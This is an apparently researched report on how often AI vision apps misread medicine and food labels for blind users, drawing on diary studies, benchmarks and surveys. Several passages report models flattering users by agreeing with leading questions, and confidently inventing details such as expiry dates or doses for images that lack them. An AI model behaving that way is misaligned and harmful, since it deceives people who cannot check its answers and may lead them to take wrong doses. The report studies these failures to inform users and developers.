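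Seven people with visual impairments then tried 12 everyday reading tasks. Three of the participants were blindfolded because they had some vision or light perception. The group completed 71% of the tasks with OrCam and 55% with Seeing AI, a difference that could be due to chance. These results date from before such apps used VLMs. OrCam still does not recommend relying on its devices to read rounded medicine bottles, according to its help page.

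Later tests are hard to compare with these figures because they measure different things. *Performance on Activities of Daily Living and User Experience* (2025) measured whether 25 people with vision loss could complete tasks with OrCam, Envision Glasses, Seeing AI and Lookout. The text tasks included reading a medicine bottle. According to Healio's *AI tools demonstrate effectiveness at helping people with vision loss complete tasks* (2025), participants were much more likely to complete each of the six text tasks with Envision, Seeing AI or Lookout than with their usual glasses or lenses alone. With OrCam, the same was true for five of the six. This is good evidence that the aids are useful, but it doesn't show what share of the words the aids read correctly. The baseline was also low for anyone who could read little or no print unaided.

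Another test, of an app for identifying eye medicines, shows how much the package can affect the result. In *Clinical Validation of a Handheld Deep Learning Tool*, text recognition found the right product in 94% of Alphagan pictures but only 54% of Rocklatan pictures. The remaining pictures of both medicines produced no match, which is much safer for the user than hearing the name of another drug.

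*Artificial Intelligence Smart Eyeglasses for the Detection and Description of Stationary Objects* (Medina, Botros and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, used Meta's glasses, which many blind people already wear. Its reading tasks included medicine and food labels, which seem to fall under "standard text". The glasses were right in 59 of 100 trials in that category, with a likely range of 45% to 74% because there were so few participants. Mean accuracy for children's books was 93%. The six participants were among the paper's authors and worked at a white table with a plain background. A blind person in a cluttered kitchen would find it harder to aim the glasses, so the 59% is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy they would get.

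## How a vision-language model reads a label and why it invents text

Even a sharp photograph of the correct side of the box can lead to a wrong answer, because a VLM works from a reduced copy of the picture and combines it with patterns learned from other text.

### From photograph to answer

The software first shrinks any picture that exceeds the model's size limits. Anthropic's published limits for Claude models on the standard tier are 1,568 pixels on each side and a total of 1,568 patches, which are squares of 28 by 28 pixels. A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would shrink to about 1,270 by 950, less than a third of its original width.

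This reduction may make small print illegible but leaves large print readable. Suppose a box 12 cm wide fills the width of the photo and shows the strength in digits 1 mm high. Each digit is about 33 pixels high in the original and about 11 in the reduced copy. If the box fills only half the width, the digits in the reduced copy are about 5 pixels high. At that size, a 6 and an 8 can differ by a single pixel. A brand name in letters 1 cm high would still be more than 50 pixels high, which fits the gap Garg and colleagues noticed between brand names and finer text.

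Some models and settings keep more detail. Anthropic's high-resolution tier allows 4,784 patches, enough to keep the same photo at about 2,200 by 1,660 pixels. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels takes up 35,344 patches in GPT-5.6 at its original size, which is over the limit, but only 2,500 at the "high" detail setting. The "low" setting reduces any picture to 512 by 512 pixels. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, tested GPT-5.5 on 1,730 exam questions about images. According to its *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, the model answered 79.0% correctly at the automatic setting and 65.2% at the low one. Photos of medicine labels lose detail in the same way as the images in those exam questions. The app's developer chooses the setting, and users can't tell from the spoken answer which one was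 used.

The model then converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the patch looks like. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical VLM as having a vision encoder that produces these vectors, a connector that converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. This process doesn't require a separate transcript of the label, so there may not be one to check the answer against.

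The language model writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates how probable every possible token is, given the image, the question and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | image, question) × P(token 2 | image, question, token 1) × …

After "Take one tablet", the words "twice a day" are fairly probable whatever the picture shows, because they often come next in ordinary text. The image vectors usually outweigh this probability when the print is clear, but when it is smeared, the model may answer "twice a day" just because the phrase is common.

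The model's input also contains text that the user never hears. The app in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study sent an instruction with each new photo, asking for a one-sentence description of whatever would be useful to a blind person. A medicine box carries more information than fits in one sentence, so the description may leave out the strength. With every follow-up question, the app sent the picture again along with the whole conversation, so a wrong strength in the first answer would become part of the input for the second.

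### Whether OCR errors sound different

OCR software is supposed to make more obvious errors than a VLM. It matches shapes to characters, so a bad picture of "100 mg" might come out as "l0O rng", which sounds wrong when a phone speaks it. A VLM given the same picture is more likely to produce "100 mg" or "200 mg", and either sounds like a proper label. Research on text reading mostly supports this difference for words, but less so for numbers.

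Lee and colleagues tested whether models transcribe misspelled text faithfully, using 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters and printed the results clearly, so a page might show "sdanartd" instead of "standard". A faithful transcription keeps the mistake. On the English pages, the word error rates of two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, were at most 0.72 percentage points higher than on unaltered pages. The rates for general-purpose VLMs were up to 6.9 points higher.

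The kinds of error differed too. When GPT-5.4-mini misread a scrambled word, it gave the original, unscrambled word in 24% of cases. For olmOCR, a VLM specialised in documents, the figure was 59%. The OCR programs never made this kind of error, but neither did Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose VLM, so not all VLMs make it. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) similarly found that models that accurately read meaningful words in photographs of everyday scenes failed on meaningless ones.

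These percentages are shares of the errors, and most altered words were not "corrected". Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but never for random letters, which resemble no real word. It did so almost only when the alteration had barely changed its internal representation of the word. Short words were restored most often, with a rate of 10% at six letters and zero at eight or more. A medicine's strength is shorter still, and one blurred digit changes it very little, so strengths may be vulnerable too. This is a guess, because the researchers altered only words.

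Damage to one word can also raise the error rate on the page's unaltered words, to as much as 7.3 times the usual rate. When Qwen3-VL-4B gave an entirely wrong word, that word usually appeared prominently elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" for "health" in a listing of diet audiobooks. The equivalent error on a medicine box would be to give a number from another line, such as the tablet count in place of the strength.

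Developers still prefer VLMs because they can read real documents more accurately than OCR programs. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on 175 poor microfilm scans of documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best VLM got a median of 1.7% of characters wrong, compared with 5.7% for docTR, the best OCR program. But where a scan contained nothing readable, most VLMs wrote plausible words, which differed between models, even though the prompt told them to mark unreadable text as illegible. Some VLMs also replaced names of people and countries with other names, mostly where the print was clear, so a good photograph reduces the risk of invented text but doesn't remove it.

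OCR can produce plausible errors too. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) used old printed books in Greek and Arabic as test material and counted how many misread words had turned into other real words.

| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five VLMs together | 27% | 45% |
| Tesseract (OCR) | 21% | 34% |
| Kraken (OCR trained on similar books) | 17% | 22% |

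The VLMs' errors were real words more often than Tesseract's, but a fifth to a third of Tesseract's errors were real words too. Someone who trusts OCR because they expect its mistakes to sound like nonsense will sometimes be wrong.

When the text is a number, OCR and VLM errors are almost equally convincing, because any string of digits is a well-formed number. OCR tends to confuse digits with similar shapes, such as reading 100 mg as 700 mg, and may produce a strength that no company makes, which an experienced patient might notice. A VLM is more likely to produce a strength that does exist, such as 200 mg. That error is much harder to catch for someone with two boxes of the same drug at home.

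Expectations don't help a model read random codes, and a separate OCR step did better on them. Lee and colleagues tested 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. VLMs reading the codes directly from the images had a median score of 68.6% on a measure that counts both missed and wrong codes. When an OCR system transcribed the page first and a language model then picked out the codes, the median was 93.5%. Some of those OCR systems were themselves small VLMs specialised in documents, so the result supports transcribing before answering more than it supports one kind of software. A lot number resembles these codes. A strength is also hard to predict exactly, but it comes from a short list of familiar values.

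### A blurred strength, worked through

The probabilities in this example are invented. A drug comes in 100 mg and 200 mg tablets, and the 200 mg tablets appear far more often in the text the model learned from. The user has the 100 mg box, but the first digit is blurred in the photograph and looks somewhat more like a 1 than a 2.

| | 100 mg | 200 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expectation, before the picture | 20% | 80% |
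| Chance that the digit would look like this | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| The two multiplied | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Rescaled to add up to 100% | 33% | 67% |

The picture alone makes 100 mg twice as likely as 200 mg, but the expectation favours 200 mg by four to one, so overall 200 mg is twice as likely. An app that always picks the most likely token will say "200 mg" every time. One that picks tokens in proportion to their probability will say "100 mg" about one time in three, so asking again may change the answer.

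A sharper photograph would fix this. If the image favored a 1 by 99 to 1, the probability of 100 mg would be 96%. If the strength were missing from the picture, only the expectation would remain, and the probability of 200 mg would be 80%.

Relying on expectation can still improve overall accuracy. Suppose that four in five boxes of this drug are 200 mg, and that a blur like this one points to the right digit two times in three. Software that uses only the blur's shape is right for 67% of boxes. The VLM outputs "200 mg" for every box and is right for 80%, but it is wrong for everyone with the rare strength. An average accuracy figure would not show this to a patient whose doctor has prescribed an unusual strength, or a tablet taken weekly instead of daily.

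A real VLM doesn't calculate the two influences separately, but researchers can estimate how much the picture contributed. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared each token's probability with and without the image:

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

In the invented example, the sharp photo raises the probability of "100" from 20% to 96%, a gain of 1.57 using natural logarithms. The blurred photo lowers the probability of "200" from 80% to 67%, a gain of −0.18, so the model would be writing a number that the photo had made less likely.

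The Greek books gave a mixed result on this measure. Wrong whole words had a lower image gain than small confusions between letters in olmOCR's output, as one would expect if learned patterns had supplied the words, but a higher image gain in Qwen3-VL-8B's output. A plausible misreading can therefore come from the picture as well as from learned expectations.

### How the question changes the answer

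Asking a model to read a label word for word is worth doing, but it doesn't make the answer dependable. "What does this say?" encourages a summary, which can omit parts of the label, and a word-for-word request leaves less room for that. Lee and colleagues tested a stronger instruction, telling two models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing. This cut the extra errors on altered text by roughly 30% to 50% but slightly increased errors on clean text. Gardella and colleagues also told models not to correct or invent anything, but the models still did both.

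A question can also suggest its own answer. "Is this the 200 mg box?" puts the number 200 into the model's input, and models tend to agree with the user, a habit researchers call sycophancy. *PENDULUM* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which leading questions made VLMs substantially less accurate. It also cites tests in which asking language models "Are you sure?" often changed their answers and lowered accuracy. According to *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), VLMs in an earlier benchmark gave up correct answers under pressure from the user, ignoring the image. Asking "What strength is on the box?" is safer because it leaves the number out. "Are you sure?" is a poor check, since the model may change its answer just because it was challenged.

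Another drawback of yes-or-no questions is that the answer can give the user no detail to check. A participant in the diary study asked whether there was any blue mould on a piece of cheese, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see it. One case can't show that the wording of the question caused the error.

The riskiest follow-up question may be about a part of the package that the camera didn't capture. A user who has photographed the front of a box might ask for the expiry date, which is on the end flap. The model should reply that the date isn't in the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this by asking models questions about images without supplying any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on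 average, and the details they invented included specific expiry dates. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in model testing, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

The experiment applies more directly to a failed upload, which a blind user might not notice, than to a picture of half a box. The visible half might make a model more cautious or less. Models also vary a great deal. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine VLMs blank images. Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. In 28.1% of all cases, measurements of a model's output showed that the blank image had registered, yet the model made up an answer anyway. Of these answers, 80% contained no sign that the image was blank.

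### Why a confident answer may be a guess

In the worked example, the model outputs "This is 200 mg" at 67% probability and would output the same sentence at 99%. The software doesn't show users these probabilities unless a developer makes it do so. A person reading a smudged label aloud would probably hesitate or say "I think", so a listener who hears neither might assume the print was clear.

Training may make this worse. Developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think this likely rewards replies that seem helpful and plausible, and penalises "I am unsure", which people dislike. They suggest this as an explanation for the errors in their study but did not test it. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports the same pattern in a study of 13 models that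 included questions the image or video could not answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the study's lead researchers, said that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", even when the material was insufficient.

Developers can train models to leave gaps where text is illegible. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from identity cards, receipts, prescriptions and similar documents with some characters blurred or covered. One situation they had in mind was a prescription with a legible dose unit but an illegible frequency. They rewarded a small model for copying legible characters and leaving a space for those nobody could recognise. On their own test, its rate of hallucination-free answers was about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

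Gardella and colleagues suggest checking whether invented text coincides with low probability, which would let software flag it. But neither a flag nor an app that announced its probabilities would warn the user of every error, because a strong enough expectation produces a high probability for a wrong answer. If the model in the worked example had started with a 99% probability for 200 mg instead of 80%, the same blurred digit would have left it with a 98% probability for the wrong strength.

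## How often AI reading aids get labels wrong

In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded what participants photographed in daily life, what they asked the app and what it answered. About a quarter of the answers to follow-up questions contained something false, as did nearly half of the answers to questions about printed text. The app used an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so both figures describe a model that has since been replaced.

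### Two weeks with VisionPal

Outside researchers cannot collect usage data from commercial apps such as Be My AI, so the study team built their own iPhone app, VisionPal, modelled on Seeing AI. After VisionPal gave a one-sentence description and answered any follow-up questions, users completed a short survey about where they were, what they had wanted to know, and how much they trusted the answer.

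The 20 participants were aged 19 to 75. Thirteen were blind and seven had low vision. All had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, so the results don't cover beginners. Each made between five and 62 entries in VisionPal. The researchers encouraged them to use the app as much as they felt comfortable, but told them not to base critical decisions only on its answers. Some participants may therefore have avoided using it on their medicines.

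Three researchers checked the app's output against the photographs and scored each first description by its number of hallucinations: 3 points for none, 2 for one, and 1 for two or more. In their example, a photo shows an aircraft luggage bin labelled 13F and 13D. A description with those labels scores 3, one that gives the seat as 12B scores 2, and one that also gets the colour of a suitcase wrong scores 1.

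The researchers first decided whether each follow-up question could be answered from the photo. Participants asked 626 questions, of which 549 were answerable. The other 77 couldn't be answered from the photo, for example because it was too blurred or left out the relevant part. The researchers then sorted the responses to the answerable questions into seven categories.

| Response | Number | Share of 549 |
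|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Partially correct: incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partially incorrect: some of it true, some false | 43 | 8% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14% |
| Abstained | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |
| No response, because of a technical failure | 18 | 3% |

The study's headline error rate of 22.2% covers the 122 responses that were incorrect or partially incorrect. An answer with the right drug but the wrong strength would be partially incorrect. The rate excludes omissions, which count as partially correct, but its denominator includes abstentions and technical failures. Of the 468 responses that answered the question, 26% contained something false.

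### Why the first descriptions did so much better

The first descriptions averaged 2.91 out of 3, and 92% of them contained no hallucinations. Only four contained two or more. The same model then answered a large share of questions about the same photographs incorrectly.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A first description loses points only for false content, so "a box of tablets on a kitchen table" scores 3 even if the user wanted the strength. A first description also doesn't have to include any particular detail, and a single sentence will usually mention what is largest and clearest. The answer to a follow-up question has to address what the user asked for, which was typically a detail that didn't stand out or a word-for-word reading of a label.

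Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite research in which models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. Conversation length can't explain much here, because the average conversation had fewer than two questions and the longest had seven. Their other suggestion, that training rewards models for giving plausible answers over admitting doubt, fits short conversations better.

The high score for descriptions was still an improvement on the same group's earlier diary study, which used Microsoft's image-captioning models from before these apps adopted VLMs. In that study, descriptions averaged 1.96 out of 3, and only 32% of 316 earned the top score. Satisfaction rose from 2.76 out of 5 in the earlier study to 4.13 in the newer one, where participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

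### Questions about printed text

Reading text was the most common request, accounting for 156 of the 549 answerable questions. The app answered 64 of these correctly or partially correctly, gave false information for 54, abstained from 28 and gave no usable response to the other 10.

Of all text questions, 34.6% produced false information. But an abstention can't lead anyone to take the wrong dose, so the error rate among answered questions is more useful to someone who has just heard an answer. That rate was 46% (54 of 118) for text questions and 19% (68 of 350) for all other questions combined.

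With only 118 answers, chance alone could put the true rate between roughly 37% and 55%. The uncertainty is wider than that because the answers came from 20 people, some of whom asked many more questions than others.

Bad photographs can't account for most of these errors. The researchers counted a question as answerable only if they could find the answer in the photo, so a sighted person could have read the text. Slight blur or small print may still have made it harder for the model to read.

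Many of the errors involved numbers. The app confused 100 mg with 200 mg and gave wrong temperatures, times and portions in cooking instructions. For one participant who often photographed ready meals, it sometimes misstated the number of servings or left out the cooking time.

The 46% covers text questions about letters, menus, signs and food packets as well as medicines, so it is not an error rate for doses. The study gives no separate rate for medicines. Large print on a flat carton is probably easier to read than the average text in the study, and a curved pill bottle is probably harder. The dosage errors show that a blind person using a mainstream model could hear the wrong strength, but they don't show how often this happened.

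The 22.2% figure excludes the 77 unanswerable questions, which include those where the app gave confident answers about unreadable text. False answers would make up 19% of all 626 questions if the app had declined all 77, and 32% if it had invented an answer to every one. The true figure depends on how often the app guessed. For a user who can't tell whether a photo is legible, this range is more relevant than the accuracy on good pictures.

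Among other kinds of question, the app correctly answered 77.1% of those about visual features such as colour, 57.9% of those asking it to identify an object, and 68.3% of those asking it to confirm something. The last figure does not show that "Is this the 100 mg box?" is a safer question than "What strength is this?", because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, and many of the things participants asked it to confirm, such as whether two men were in a photo, were easier to make out than small print.

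### Be My AI in everyday use

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani reported on in October 2026. The researchers studied Be My AI itself instead of building a copy. Eleven blind people tried it in the laboratory, then kept diaries while using it on their own for ten days. This produced 418 interactions, 363 of them from the diaries. The researchers wanted to know how users could control the answers, so they didn't calculate an error rate for labels, but their examples show how reading a package can go wrong.

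In the diaries, a typical interaction contained ten words from the user and 160 from the app. Users couldn't send a question with the first photo, so they had to listen to a general description before asking for the detail they wanted. In the laboratory, participants consistently complained of too much information when the app read out whole ingredient lists. One wanted to ask about protein before taking the picture so she wouldn't have to hear everything else.

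Of the 363 diary interactions, 286 (79%) were short and gave participants what they needed, 53 were fairly short and failed, and 24 were long with mixed results. Success meant that the participant reported getting the information, so a misreading that nobody noticed would count as a success. The 79% therefore isn't comparable with the 57% of answers that researchers judged correct in the diary study.

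Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that a few participants accepted wrong readings without noticing the errors. This typically happened with text in complicated layouts, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, where participants had no easy way to check the reading. A medicine carton with a pharmacy label stuck on it also has a complicated layout.

Participants caught errors when the answer clashed with something they already knew. The app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, and the user knew the bag couldn't be that old. It read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the user asked whether it was $69.99. The app then confirmed the lower price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reread the picture or just accepted the correction. A similar error on a medicine label would turn 2.5 mg into 25 mg, ten times the strength. An experienced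 patient might notice, but someone starting a new medicine may not know what strength to expect.

Other failures came from the photographs, where the needed text was often missing or unreadable, especially on packaging. Sending more pictures solved 66% of these cases. One woman photographed bottles from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one. Another took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the instructions, then gave up. The app tended to give general advice, such as holding the camera steady, when the problem was that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame.

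The app also repeatedly left out whole sections of a large restaurant menu that one participant photographed, and she had to keep asking before she learned what they all were. If it left out warnings on a medicine box in the same way, the user might not know that anything was missing.

The study provides little evidence about doses. Several participants asked the app for advice about medicines, not for a label reading, and it referred them to professionals. Two said they would ask a sighted person about medication rather than risk an error. If other users are equally careful, diary studies will include few readings of medicine labels, where errors matter most, and those few will come from people more willing to take the risk.

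The researchers have published 408 of the interactions, including images and conversations, so others could count the misread labels among them, though the results would apply to a version of the app that is no longer new. The National Federation of the Blind's *Research Participation Request* from January 2025 invited blind people to join a study of Be My AI. It was probably for this project, in which case the data are from about 2025.

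### Questions the picture cannot answer

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested several skills, including whether models recognise when a picture doesn't contain the answer. The study began with a survey of 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. Of these, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it, and 9% would not, for reasons that included accuracy and reliability. Inaccuracy was also a major complaint about the tools, and many respondents found it hard to check whether an answer was right.

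The researchers drew on the survey to choose five tests: describing photos, answering questions about photos, reading braille, recognising objects in video and answering questions about video. They ran the tests on thirteen models whose weights anyone can download, each with at most 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Models this small are cheaper and faster to run than the largest commercial ones, but usually less capable.

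Some of the questions about video couldn't be answered from the video. In one example, the user asked what a parcel said, but the writing wasn't legible in the clip. The correct response was that the video didn't contain enough information, but the model answered "Amazon", a sensible guess about parcels in general.

In the paper's preprint, Karamolegkou and colleagues reported that seven models that accept video scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on the unanswerable questions. Prompting the models to express uncertainty helped little. Adding "say so if you are not sure" to the prompt may therefore prevent fewer invented doses than a developer expects, at least with small models like these.

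The photo test used pictures and questions from VizWiz. In English, accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 75.6%. The two best models, Paligemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, were trained on data that included VizWiz, which probably gave them an advantage. The researchers then translated 500 questions and their reference answers into 34 other languages. No model scored above 45% on average, and Paligemma fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. Models lost some marks because they answered in English when the question was in another language. Even so, an accuracy figure measured in English may not apply to someone who asks about a label in Greek.

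Most of these models would have been little help in reading the braille on a European medicine box from a photograph. On computer-generated images of braille sentences, seven of the eight models tested scored 10 or below on a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to the correct text. The eighth, Qwen2-VL, scored 73.8.

The models also gave generic descriptions. The researchers inspected captions from two of the best models on pictures with culturally specific content. About a third were accurate but left out details such as names, symbols or writing in other scripts. Like the first descriptions in the diary study, these captions contained nothing false but could omit the text that identified the object.

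Hildebrandt's article about the study opens with a blind person picking the wrong one of two nearly identical medicine boxes on an AI app's advice. The scene is plausible, but it isn't one of the study's results, since none of the five tests measured the reading of medicine labels.

### What laboratory accuracies leave out

Systems for recognising medicines usually do a narrower job in better conditions than the aids in the diary study, so the high accuracy often reported for them does not necessarily contradict its findings. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) covers 91 studies published between January 2016 and September 2026. Many of the systems identify loose pills, for example from the code stamped on them, and others read text on packages.

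Most of the studies covered a limited number of medicines and used pictures from a single institution, taken under tightly controlled conditions. Few researchers tested their systems on pictures from another source (external validation), so high scores may partly depend on the test pictures having the same camera and lighting as the training pictures. Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan also call for better control of leakage, where test pictures overlap with training pictures. If ten photos of the same pill are split between the two sets, the system can score well by recognising that pill.

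The review also found few studies that tested systems on medicines they weren't trained on. A simple classifier chooses from a fixed list of, say, 200 drugs. If a pharmacist dispenses a new generic that isn't on the list, the classifier can only name one of the 200, unless its developers have added a "none of these" answer. Accuracy measured only on those 200 drugs doesn't include these errors.

The two reviewers assessed each study's methods separately and agreed on 97.7% of 728 judgements, so their criticisms seem to depend little on who was judging. There were also few studies of real deployment or clinical testing. Sai Sachin and Karthikeyan therefore warn against treating accurate recognition as proof that a system makes patients safer.

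Even perfect pill recognition would answer only some of a blind patient's questions. A system could identify a tablet as 100 mg of a particular drug, but the directions for taking it are on the pharmacy's label. A vision-language model can try to read that label, but its accuracy in naming pills doesn't show how accurately it reads directions.

### Tests of newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a current model gives blind people a wrong dose from photographs of their own medicines. The same seems true of ingredient lists and nutrition tables. Each available study lacks a recent model, blind people's own photographs, or a separate score for the critical fields.

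Garg and colleagues came close to measuring how often AI misreads medicine labels, using product pictures from VizWiz. But the best model they tested, GPT-4.1, is no longer current, and they didn't score directions or ingredients. The 2026 test of Meta's glasses mixed medicine and food labels with other text. Lee and colleagues tested newer models, but on clearly printed pages.

*VIABench*, a benchmark published in July 2026, uses video collected from blind people. It doesn't measure label reading, but current models struggled to provide comprehensive support, especially when they had to alert the user to something at the right moment without being asked. That skill would be useful for warning someone that the camera has missed half the label.

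| Study | What it tested | Blind or low-vision people's own pictures | Separate accuracy for doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Yes | No, only examples of errors |
| Karamolegkou and colleagues | 13 small open models | In some tests | No |
| Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues | Be My AI, versions 6.0 to 6.3 | Yes | No |
| Garg and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and three others | Yes | No |
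| Test of Meta's glasses | Glasses, published 2026 | No, a laboratory set-up | No |
| *VIABench* | Models current in mid-2026 | Yes, video | No |

Newer models are probably better at reading labels than the GPT-4o of 2024. Description accuracy jumped between the two diary studies, which suggests that such figures can go out of date quickly. It would be wrong to tell someone using a reading aid today that nearly half of its text answers contain false information.

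Current models may still have this problem. If a current model makes a tenth as many errors on text as GPT-4o did, about 4.6% of its answers will contain something false, and a person who reads two labels a week will hear about five such answers a year. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong digit in a lot number, but nobody can say how many would be wrong doses without a separate score for each field.

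The diary study had 118 text answers. Even if a model read that many doses without an error, its true error rate could still be about 2.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 error-free readings from many different people and packages.

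## Why blind people rely on the answers

Blind and low-vision people use AI to read text despite these errors. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit. Of the 1,735 participants, 1,070 had a disability. Among the blind and low-vision participants, 79% used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. The researchers analysed the answers of 290 blind and low-vision users. Reading text was their most common use (93%), and 76% used AI to find out details of an object, such as what was in a can. About half (51%) used AI at least once a day.

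These figures don't explain why someone acts on an answer. A person might take the tablet an app has picked out because they have no other way to read the box. They might have other help but prefer to ask an app, for privacy for example, or they might believe the app is right. The remedy depends on the reason. An accessible label would remove the need for an app, but someone who wants privacy may still use one, and someone who overrates the app's accuracy needs better information about its errors.

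### What 86 people use AI for

The most detailed evidence on packages comes from the survey Garg and colleagues ran in March 2025. All 86 respondents lived in the United States, used a screen reader and regularly used AI to describe images. More than 80% had a bachelor's degree or higher. The survey therefore shows how experienced users divide tasks between AI and people, but it can't be used to estimate how common any habit is among blind people in general.

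| Task | Would always or mostly use only AI |
|---|---|
| Reading a food label | 59 (69%) |
| Identifying toiletries | 58 (67%) |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 55 (64%) |
| Reading a medication label | 39 (45%) |
| Checking for allergens | 32 (37%) |
| Comparing two products | 27 (31%) |
| Checking an expiry date | 23 (27%) |

The researchers were surprised that 39 people relied mainly on AI for medication labels, because several of the tools warn against it. For food, 27 more people would trust AI to read the label in general than to read the allergen information on it, where a mistake could make someone seriously ill.

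When safety mattered most, 46 respondents leaned towards human help. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of 39 for medication labels, because the two groups add up to 85 and could consist almost entirely of different people. "Reading a medication label" can also mean identifying a bottle rather than checking a dose. Someone with five familiar bottles may only want to know which one they are holding, and can compare the answer with what they remember.

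### When nothing else can read the label

Some blind people rely on AI because they have no better option. Few prescriptions come with an accessible label, and most over-the-counter medicines and foods don't have one. Human help isn't always available, and Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) note in *Misfitting With AI* that connecting to a human assistant can take time or cost money.

People may also use an app despite doubts about it because they need access. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 BLV people in the United States about using AI in place of a person. Some avoided companies they distrusted, but others used those companies' tools when they had no other accessible option. Sarah Malaier, a policy adviser at AFB, made a similar point on the foundation's podcast, AccessWorld. She guessed that many people dislike using AI to read sensitive documents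 but do it because they need access.

But need can't fully explain this reliance, at least among people like those surveyed. Half of Garg and colleagues' respondents used an app with human interpreters at least weekly to identify products. McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About "Sighted" Assistance* describes a 2023 survey in which about 64% of 325 respondents regularly used apps such as Be My Eyes and Aira. Many people who ask AI about a medicine could therefore use the same phone to ask a person.

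None of these surveys reports how often people had no way other than AI to read a medicine label. Without that figure, nobody can say how much less blind people would rely on AI if every medicine had an accessible label.

### Privacy, speed and independence

A medicine's name can reveal a diagnosis to a volunteer who reads out the label. Of Garg and colleagues' 86 respondents, 48 would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most. One wrote, "If I ask a human, someone will know." When the concern was data privacy, 40 leaned towards asking a person, since a photograph sent to an AI service may reach several companies.

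In AFB's survey, this preference depended heavily on what happened to the picture. Asked to imagine reading sensitive information, 60% of users would choose AI over a human reader if the tool didn't save or share images, with no difference between disabled and non-disabled users. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users would still choose AI, compared with 28% of non-disabled users. The 17% includes sighted people with other disabilities.

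Be My AI, which sends pictures to OpenAI's model, is closer to the second case. If people acted on these stated preferences, few disabled users would choose such an app over a person for a sensitive label. Those who use it anyway may have no suitable person to ask, may not know where the picture goes, or may care less in practice than their survey answers suggest. One of Dey and colleagues' participants said she had at first been wary of photographing things like cards, but "convenience kind of wins".

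Independence is also part of the attraction. According to AccessWorld, 36% of disabled people in AFB's survey put privacy above independence, compared with 43% of people without disabilities. About 37% of both groups rated the two equally. That leaves at most 27% of disabled people who put independence first, so the survey gives little reason to think that blind people readily give up privacy for it.

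For blind people, independence partly means asking others for help less often. Dey and colleagues' participants used AI for small, frequent questions so that they could save requests to family and friends for things that needed a person. AI can also describe things better than the person available. Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people for *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, and almost all appreciated that Be My AI gave fuller descriptions than the sentence or two they got from sighted people.

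Speed is a weaker reason for relying on the answers than it appears. With the tool they used most, 41 of Garg and colleagues' respondents needed two to four minutes to get the product information they wanted, and 17 needed five to nine. Most took two or three photographs. Calling a volunteer could be quicker, although the caller would have to speak to a stranger.

In McDonnall's survey, only 2.6% of app users preferred AI help to human help, while 28.2% preferred a human and 69.2% said it depended on the task. Be My AI was new then, and better models may have changed some users' preferences since.

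### Why the answers seem right

Most users think AI descriptions are accurate. In AFB's survey, 68% of disabled users rated them "mostly" or "extremely" accurate, compared with 59% of non-disabled users. This difference seems odd at first, because blind people often take worse photographs and ask about harder things.

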